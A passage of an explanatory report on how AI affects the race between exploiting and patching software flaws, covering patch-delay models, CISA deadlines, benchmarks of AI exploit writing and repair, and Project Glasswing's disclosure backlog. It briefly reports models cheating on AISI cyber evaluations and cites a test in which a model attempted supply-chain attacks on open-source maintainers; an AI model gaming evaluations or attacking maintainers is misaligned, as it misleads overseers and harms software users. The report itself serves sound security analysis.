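Publishing exploit code seems to speed up attacks, although the evidence conflicts. Cyentia found that when someone published code before a patch existed, attacks began 98 days earlier on average, and system owners patched no sooner. Mandiant found no consistent link in 2023 between the date an exploit became public and the date attackers first used it. Researchers and criminals may also favor the same flaws, which would make published code look more influential than it is.

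AI can't explain most of this decline. The mean had fallen to five days for flaws disclosed in 2023 and below zero for those disclosed in 2024, before AI agents could carry out such attacks with little help. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release, credits AI with cutting the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. But the breach data behind it come from 2025 and, as Verizon acknowledges, predate the latest models. If AI speeds up exploit writing, the effect should appear mainly in n-days, and Google's count of exploited n-days more than doubled in 2026.

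The date of first use is also a poor guide to when an ordinary organization comes under attack. According to Qualys, attackers linked to China used Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool, against chosen targets a month before disclosure. Russian military intelligence used it against hundreds of Ukrainian targets after disclosure, and ransomware gangs adopted it later still. For most organizations with the flaw, the dangerous period began after first use, the point at which the race to patch is treated as over.

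Qualys also examined 52 heavily exploited flaws with complete timelines. Attackers had used half of them before disclosure, and for 88% of them the average organization patched after the first attack. Qualys acknowledges that its sample may lean toward famous cases. The comparison also makes defenders look less successful than they were, because an organization that patched after the first attack on someone else may still have avoided harm.

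### An example with a 30-day half-life

Suppose owners patch at a constant rate with a half-life of 30 days, and attackers begin on the mean date that Mandiant gives. The table shows the share of systems still unpatched on that date, and what that share would be if owners patched twice as fast. The 2025 mean is an estimate.

| Flaws disclosed in | Mean time-to-exploit | Still open, 30-day half-life | Still open, 15-day half-life |
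|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 23% | 5% |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days | 36% | 13% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 48% | 23% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 89% | 79% |
| 2024 | −1 day | 100% | 100% |
| 2025 | −7 days | 100% | 100% |

The share still open at the first attack rises from 23% to 100%, even though defenders are no slower than before. Patching twice as fast removes more than three quarters of the exposure in the first row, about a tenth in the row for 2023, and none after that. Using the mean date is a simplification, since attackers first attack some flaws long before that date and others long after.

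Patch speed still matters when attacks begin before a patch is available, because attacks continue after the first one. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems are patched every 30 days (a 30-day half-life), the average system stays open for 43 days after the patch appears. If attacks begin a week before the patch, the average system is exposed to them for 50 days. With a 15-day half-life, it is exposed for 29 days. Qualys uses a similar measure, multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stays open. For Follina, an average organization with 400 vulnerable machines accumulated about 33,000 machine-days of exposure, 36% of it before disclosure and 44% from the machines patched most slowly.

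If the number of systems doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 and the half-life stays at 30 days, about 17,800 systems are still unpatched when attacks begin on day five, instead of 8,900. An exploit that spreads automatically to every unpatched system then compromises twice as many, which improves the attackers' return on that exploit. The share compromised is still 89%, so no owner is at greater risk. If each intrusion took hours of skilled work, as in the earlier example of scarce labor, the number of victims might not rise at all.

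As an organization adds servers, it takes longer to patch all of them, even if it patches the typical server just as quickly. These shares don't show that delay. An intruder may need only one unpatched machine, so the organization is exposed until it has patched the last one. If servers are patched independently with a half-life of 30 days, the median time to patch them all is about 117 days for ten servers, 215 for a hundred and 315 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase adds roughly 100 days. This may partly explain why Verizon's median of 43 days for a complete fix is so much longer than Abbasi's median of nine days for a single copy. An organization that installs a patch everywhere at once avoids most of this delay.

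### Devices that nobody patches

The half-life formula assumes that every system is eventually patched. Abbasi puts the long tail in 2025 at 9%, or about 47 million flaw-and-machine pairs with no prospect of repair soon. Some of those machines are forgotten. Others can't be patched because the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, or because taking them offline would interrupt a service that people depend on.

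A tail of this size greatly increases the number of systems that stay unpatched in the long run. Out of a million systems with a 30-day half-life, only about 220 would still be unpatched after a year. If owners never patch 9% of them, about 90,000 would be. Doubling the number of systems would add another 90,000, which attackers can exploit for as long as the machines stay connected. Each neglected device also becomes more vulnerable with age, because nobody fixes the new flaws that researchers and attackers find in it.

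Here growth can raise the share of open systems as well as their number. If half of the second million never receive patches, the share still open after a year rises from 9% to about 30%. A well-maintained computer is no more exposed than before, unless attackers use the neglected machines to reach it. But the average system is less safe, because the new systems are patched less reliably than the old ones. This kind of growth seems plausible wherever people connect cheap devices whose makers lose interest in them.

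A patch may also have to pass through several companies. Nappa and colleagues cite a median delay of 30 to 40 weeks for flaws in the core of Android, where phone manufacturers had to deliver the fix. A safe computer can become vulnerable again when someone installs an old version of a program, for instance from a printer's driver package.

Edge devices such as firewalls and routers are exposed to the internet and patched slowly. Qualys found that owners typically fixed flaws on ordinary computers in under 14 days, but took a median of 232 days to fix a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, the software on many routers. Attackers had been using that flaw for 30 days before it was disclosed. Mandiant found spy groups exploiting the lack of monitoring on such devices. Intruders using one back door, called BRICKSTORM, which survived restarts and ordinary repairs, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many companies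 keep their logs for only 90 days, so they can't find out how the intruders got in.

Sometimes the only way to fix a vulnerable device is to replace it. In February 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to identify edge devices that no longer get security updates and replace them within 12 to 18 months (Paganini, 2026, *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices*). The order applies only to those agencies. A small business with an old router has no deadline and may not know that the updates have stopped.

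### Shorter official deadlines

On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) replaced its general patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies with risk-based ones, partly because AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack. According to the patching company Automox, agencies previously had 15 days to fix flaws in systems open to the internet and roughly two weeks for any flaw on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The new deadlines depend on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them.

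Federal civilian agencies now have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* describes these as flaws in exposed systems that attackers already exploit, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control. The order gives agencies 180 days to comply, until December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules.

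A three-day deadline is far from current practice. With a 30-day half-life, owners patch only 7% of systems in three days, and reaching 90% would require a half-life of less than a day. Patching on time also doesn't undo earlier attacks. If attackers began using a zero-day a week before the three days started, an agency that patches on the third day has been exposed for ten days. CISA therefore requires agencies in some cases to check whether an intruder got in before they installed the patch.

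The directive lets agencies postpone fixing lower-risk flaws to make room for urgent ones. That is sensible if an organization can completely fix only a few listed flaws a year, but it depends on urgent cases being rare. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them (CyberScoop, 2026).

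## Controlled tests of AI at finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

CISA shortened its deadlines partly because it expected AI to speed up attacks on newly patched flaws. Controlled tests measure that speed more directly than records of real attacks do. Researchers have tested models at finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, but have tested repair much less than exploitation.

### Finding flaws

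Testers can measure what share of flaws a system finds only if they know how many exist. Nobody knows that for real software, so the best-known public test, the AI Cyber Challenge, used flaws that the organizers had planted. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the challenge for two years and announced the results of the final in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that searched 54 million lines of code without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43.

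The updated version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the share of planted flaws that the systems found as 86% and the share they patched as 68%. CyberScoop had earlier reported 77% and 61%, based on a total of 70 planted flaws, which the organizers later corrected to 63. The announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they identified.

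These are combined totals for seven systems, so a defender who ran only one would probably have found fewer flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, and its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each success as a task, whether it is a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these. The same slides put total spending in the final at $359,000. The teams found 72 distinct flaws, including 18 real ones that nobody had planted, so each flaw cost about $5,000. The $152 figure is useful for comparing systems, but $5,000 per flaw is closer to what a defender would pay to run all seven.

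Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested nine leading models on both kinds, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. All nine scored close to the maximum on a planted flaw and zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large code library, although one had analyzed the vulnerable component correctly. One flaw is not enough to estimate a success rate, but the contrast is a reason to treat the 86% as an upper estimate for the systems of 2025.

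Newer models find unknown flaws in real products under test conditions. The security company Irregular runs the FrontierCyber test, which gives models a security goal on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models from 2026.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
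| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels don't match how difficult the tasks are for a model. The test also combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so a model fails if it finds a flaw but can't exploit it.

It is therefore hard to tell how fast discovery alone is improving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the best models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark it found for discovering flaws in source code. Companies reported many more flaws after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, but they were also spending much more on searching, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest gains were in raising fewer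 false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model uses N, the total number of flaws in the code, which is unknown for real software. A test with planted flaws measures what share of a known N a defender can find. A search of real software gives only a count, so 18 real flaws could be most of those in the code or a tiny fraction.

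### Turning flaws into exploits

Exploits are easier to score because an exploit either works or doesn't. Epoch AI combined 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit construction, into one index and compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

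The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger than an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Some people had dismissed the excitement about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 scored about as well, and Epoch AI traced part of this confusion to some testers' use of the early version. Many of the benchmarks in the comparison were also too easy to separate the two models.

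Benchmarks that Epoch AI considered hard enough in June didn't stay hard for long. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model a description of one of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, and scores the model on how much control it gains. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Epoch AI lists 17% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for its successor, Mythos 5. Irregular, which developed the test, lists 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

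The experiment most directly relevant to patch delay comes from Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) measured how quickly models could use a recently released security patch to develop an attack on unpatched systems. The experiment used 18 patches for the Firefox browser, whose source code is public, and 21 for the core of Windows, whose source code is not. The models had no internet access, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards on its public models.

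In the first stage, the model had to crash the unpatched version without crashing the patched one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. In the second, it had to produce a full exploit, which meant running code of the attacker's choice in Firefox or taking full control of a Windows machine from an ordinary user's account. Each model had three tries per flaw at each stage.

| Flaws the model succeeded on | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
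|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash (of 18) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: full exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crash (of 21) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: full exploit | 0 | 8 |

The two models were fairly close at locating flaws but far apart at exploiting them, which agrees with Epoch AI's assessment. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. In 50 tries at crashing Firefox with each of the 18 flaws, it succeeded every time on seven, while Opus 4.8 did so on one.

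Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. By comparison, the WannaCry worm appeared 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used, and in a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 n-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. CISA's new three-day deadline is much shorter than those intervals, but about six times as long as Mythos Preview took to produce all eight Firefox exploits.

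The Firefox case also shows that a patch can be public before anybody can install it. Mozilla publishes each fix in Firefox's source code first, and the median wait before the fix was released to users was 19 days. An attacker who watched the source code with a model like Mythos Preview could have had an exploit more than two weeks before any ordinary user had the patch. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates.

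In the model of Allodi, Massacci and Williams, attackers ignore most flaws because the fixed cost of an exploit is high. At $2,000, an exploit would pay for itself after 2,000 machines if each one yielded a dollar. That fee doesn't include finding targets, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection. The Windows exploits are also useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an intruder would still need a way in.

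Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview used 13 of those to crash the machine and at least one to take full control of it. Many organizations use such ratings to decide what to patch first, and the ratings reflect how hard flaws are for human experts to exploit. If the ratings no longer predict which flaws attackers can use, organizations may be postponing the wrong patches.

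The researchers' timings somewhat favor the models. They took the fastest of three tries for each flaw and tested Firefox's code engine on its own, without the complete browser's further defenses. But they also capped each try at three million tokens, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has found that raising such caps changes how capable a model appears.

Another Anthropic test measured return on effort by pricing what a model could steal. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, in a simulator so that nobody lost money. Both models found two unknown flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of about 6% before the cost of turning the stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money, but these models are much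 weaker than those of late 2026. Mythos Preview later exploited all 405 contracts in a set that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025, though the robberies were public and it may have learned of some in training.

### Attacking a whole network

An exploit for one program is only part of an intrusion. Early tests of AI hacking mostly used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles lack realism and complexity and provide little information about defensive monitoring. The institute therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through from beginning to end.

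AISI's first well-known cyber range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network deliberately built with a route to the target. According to AISI, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. A newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

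The institute then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has automated security controls, and it contains no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help.

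| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

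*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the models applied known techniques but also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, among other criteria, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

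Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions will do for a user. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, so they started roughly like an attacker who had already broken in, though without login credentials. The test therefore measured how a model moves through a network more than how it gets in from outside. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so there was less to navigate but there were also fewer ways in. The institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

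Safeguards matter less once open-weight models reach the same level. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that lag held for Zero Energy, an open-weight model would solve it between about March and June 2027. AISI cautioned, however, that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps. Open-weight models are already cheaper to run. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's cost for a long run on a range as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model with cheaper runs may still cost more per success, since a weaker model may need many more runs or never finish.

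Models also sometimes cheat by reaching a goal in a way the testers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Xiao and colleagues tried to rule this out by rerunning each Windows exploit on a fresh machine and having another model check the work. Without such checks, cheating may account for part of a high score.

### Repairing flaws

A useful patch stops the exploit without breaking the rest of the program, and the maintainer has to accept it before anyone can install it. A test's success rate can vary widely depending on which of these it requires. Suppose an AI system writes patches for 100 flaws. If 80 stop the exploit, 10 of those break another function, and maintainers accept half of the remaining 70, the success rate is 80%, 70% or 35%.

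The AI Cyber Challenge is the best-known test that covers repair. The systems patched 43 (80%) of the 54 planted flaws they found, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. Some patches changed a single line, and one was more than 300 lines long. DARPA doesn't report how many other patches failed or broke the software, so the 80% can't be split into the three counts above.

The teams patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C programs, according to DARPA. Success rates for the two languages had been similar on the planted flaws. Six flaws is a small sample, but the difference again suggests that tests on planted flaws overstate the systems' abilities. C programs run much of the internet's basic infrastructure, and mistakes in how they handle memory cause many of the flaws that attackers value most.

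The teams patched 11 real flaws, but for three of them they had no input that triggered the flaw. A defender normally tests a patch by running the attack again and checking that it fails, which isn't possible without such an input. DARPA was still reporting the real flaws to maintainers when it announced the results, so its figures don't show how many patches the maintainers accepted.

Models have a longer record of repairing ordinary bugs. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a report of a real bug and checks whether its repair passes the project's tests. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 71.7%, compared with 48.9% for o1, released two months earlier. Such scores show that models can change code without breaking what the tests cover, but they are weaker evidence about security. A project's tests check that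 the program does what it should for ordinary users, while an attacker looks for inputs that nobody thought to test.

### Whether AI attacks better than it repairs

Guo and colleagues made the broadest comparison of AI in attack and defense. They graded AI's effect on each step of attack and defense on a four-level scale, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. They concluded that AI had influenced defense less than offense and would probably help attackers more in the short term. AI had made progress in detecting threats, but defenders had not widely used it to sort and fix flaws. They thought better testing, safer software design and giving defenders early access to new models could eventually tip the balance toward defense.

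Their grades record what people had published or deployed by early 2025, so a low grade for repair may mean only that few defenders had tried it. Some of their judgments about attack are also out of date. They described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as being at the level of a working practitioner but not an expert, and they left out attacks on cryptography as beyond AI's abilities. Since then, models have compromised Zero Energy, and Anthropic has used Claude to find an attack that significantly weakens a proposed digital signature scheme.

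The raw success rates don't show that models are worse at repair. In 2025 the AI Cyber Challenge systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they had found, and 61% of the real ones. In 2026 Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, built full exploits for 44% of the Firefox flaws and 38% of the Windows ones. But these rates come from different tasks. Mozilla and Microsoft have spent years making their products hard to exploit, and the AI Cyber Challenge did not test whether a maintainer would use the patch.

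Part of the apparent gap comes from what researchers choose to test. Of the 15 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, only one is explicitly about defense, and it tests models on writing rules for detecting attacks, while none of the 15 scores patches. A trend line therefore exists for exploitation but not for repair, so nobody can say how many months ahead or behind repair is.

The way tests count success also favors attack. Several of the benchmarks credit a model if any of its 8, 12 or 16 tries succeeds. A model that succeeds on 10% of its tries will succeed at least once in 16 tries 81% of the time. That is a fair measure for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught, because a working exploit is easy to recognize. It would be a poor measure for a maintainer who has one good patch among 16 candidates and no reliable way to tell it from the others, which are subtly wrong.

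This difference would remain if researchers tested both tasks equally. An exploit has to do one thing once, and a program can check whether it did. A patch must stop every version of the attack and preserve everything else the software does, including undocumented behavior that other programs depend on. So models probably have a disadvantage at repair, but it seems to lie more in confirming that a patch is correct than in writing one.

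Skill at exploitation reduces that disadvantage. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its ability to build exploits, which prove that suspected flaws are real. Chauvin considers this the only defensive use of exploit writing, and notes that some companies now ask for a demonstration with each bug report instead of a long description. Whoever writes the patch can also test it against that demonstration. DARPA's program manager, Andrew Carney, also saw evidence that a system that has found a flaw may be better able to repair it.

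Chauvin still expects exploit writing to help attackers much more than defenders overall. By his count, about 4,000 new flaws were rated critical in 2025, while CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of those under attack. He attributes most of that 17-fold difference to attackers' lack of time, which AI would remove. He thinks attackers' advantage will fade as defenders find and fix the flaws that exploits need. He is more worried about live intrusions of the kind Zero Energy simulates, which he thinks could remain a problem for a long time because many small organizations have weak defenses.

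### What the tests leave out

The most important thing missing from the network tests was a security team. Zero Energy had automated controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access. In Lohn's delay model, the lack of a security team sets the detection rate λ to zero, and an attacker with unlimited time gets through any number of layers, as long as each can eventually be breached.

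If defenders were present, the models' speed would matter a great deal. Suppose a security team takes 24 hours on average to notice an intruder and is equally likely to do so at any moment. An intruder who needs 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, has a 17% chance of finishing unnoticed. The chance rises to 53% at GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours, and to 80% at the speed of its fastest run. These figures assume that the models would work just as fast while trying to hide and would be no easier to notice than a person. Either assumption could be very wrong.

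Leaving out defenders makes attackers look stronger than they are, but these ranges also make attackers look weaker in other ways. They have no one who could open a phishing email. Zero Energy's designers also followed good security practice throughout, while many real networks belong to the trailing-edge organizations that Murphy and Stone describe. Those networks might be more like The Last Ones, which models could complete months earlier.

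Tests of repair end when the patch is written, before it is installed. The AI Cyber Challenge systems took 45 minutes to write a patch, while the median organization in Verizon's data took 43 days to install an existing one on all its affected machines. Even a system that wrote perfect patches instantly would hardly shorten that wait. Windows Autopatch, a service that Xiao and colleagues consider fast, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. A test that measured defense as thoroughly as Zero Energy measures attack would give an AI system a network of real machines, some of which can't go offline, and count how many were safe a week later.

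The tests also use software that somebody still maintains, and better patch writing doesn't help devices that nobody can update. Xiao and colleagues expect devices that are slow or difficult to patch, such as medical equipment and industrial controls, to become more exposed as the cost of an exploit falls.

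## AI-assisted discovery and repair in use

In 2026, companies began looking for flaws in software that millions of people use, with searches like those in the tests. They found them far faster than the code's owners could fix them, except where a company had enough in-house staff to make the repairs.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on April 7 to give the makers of widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than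 human testers do.

By October the count was much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from scans of open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some of the partners answered, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as great. The figure doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners fixed.

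The security writer Bruce Schneier had already criticized the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the data "fishy" because almost none of the flaws had patches, and he objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

The open-source results are easier to check, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with a count for each stage between finding a flaw and patching it. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded some of the first figures in May. A candidate is a suspected flaw that a model has reported but nobody has confirmed.

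| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled to about 4,500. At about 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog. It will probably take less time, because many of the reports are recent and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without a public notice.

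In the search models described earlier, a flaw is gone once a defender finds it. On this dashboard, that is true of fewer than 2% of the candidates. An attacker can still find a flaw that is waiting in Anthropic's queue.

VulnCheck's harsh outside audit of the project, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), notes that Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws marked only 217 as fixed in November, 15 more than in September. The ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard, though. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September, about 200 more than the ledger showed in November. By either count, only a small fraction of the discovered flaws have been patched.

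### Firefox

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had engineers ready to fix what the models found. In early 2026, Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code over two weeks. The scan led to 112 reports, of which 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities, 14 of them rated high severity (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*). In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150, which fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

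Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox during 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. AI found 271 of April's flaws. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about two thirds of them with AI models. AI therefore found at least 80% of the flaws Mozilla fixed that month.

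The stronger model explains only part of the jump from 22 to 271. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful. After Anthropic's first reports, it built a system that runs many copies of a model at once. Each copy looks for a bug in one file and has to write a test that triggers it, which lets the model discard wrong guesses. The system then removes duplicates and passes the flaws to engineers. Mozilla was already finding many flaws this way with Opus 4.6, so the increase also reflects a better method and much more searching.

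Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. A flaw can be rated high without a working exploit because Mozilla, to save time, assumes that any flaw of this type could be exploitable. An attacker usually needs more than one flaw to take over the browser, because they also have to escape its sandbox.

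Mozilla also learned from the attacks that failed. Researchers had sometimes escaped the sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's code. Mozilla had changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects, rather than fixing each case. Its logs show that the models tried this route many times without success. The design change also protects code that Mozilla hasn't written yet, unlike fixes to 271 separate flaws.

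TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition better than most software.

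### Other large software makers

Google and Microsoft, both Glasswing partners, also fixed far more flaws than usual in 2026. *Black Hat USA 2026* (WeLiveSecurity, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly updates fixed 169 flaws in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Only 208 of June's 571 were directly Microsoft's, so the totals overstate the rise in Microsoft's own flaws. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists 127 security fixes in a spring release of Google's Chrome, up from 30, and at least 52 from Apple, up from 20. These totals don't separate flaws found by AI from the rest.

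Google has also adjusted its Android and Chrome bug bounties to favor the reports with the most security value, after spending more than $17 million on bounties in 2025, over 40% more than the year before. Pesoli and colleagues expect this shift to continue. They argue that as suspected flaws become easier to find, a report will be worth paying for mainly if it includes a reliable test, an analysis of the danger or a fix.

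### What it costs to get from a report to a fix

Pesoli and colleagues split the cost of one accepted fix into stages:

C = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

C_G is the cost of generating candidate vulnerabilities, C_V is the cost of checking them, C_R is the cost of preparing a fix with its tests, and C_T is the cost of the maintainers' own review and release work. N is the number of candidates, and π is the share that are real vulnerabilities. AI has mainly reduced C_G.

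The first Firefox scan shows how little a cheaper model might save. It found 22 vulnerabilities in 112 reports, so π, the share of reports that identify a vulnerability, was about 20%, and finding each one meant reading about five reports. Pesoli and colleagues assume that checking a report took half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour, or $5,600 to $56,000 in total, and that running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000. These are guesses, since nobody published the real figures. If the model cost $10,000 and the checking $24,500, each vulnerability cost about $1,570, excluding the cost of fixing it. A free model would have cut that by 29%, while raising π to 80% would have cut it by three quarters.

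Stenberg's slides quote a more lopsided case from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would have cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

Anthropic's own queue is also held up at human review. The company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities as of October 8, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, there were almost 9,000 more candidates, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

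A backlog remains after outside review. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known or were unlikely to be fixed by maintainers, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report others. It sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without outside review, which reduces its own backlog but adds to theirs.

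Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, according to Anthropic's May update, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Release adds more time because many projects hold fixes for the next scheduled version. The dashboard lists a flaw as "patched" once the maintainers publish the fix. It doesn't track installation, which took owners weeks or months more in the studies of patch delay.

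### The backlog at curl

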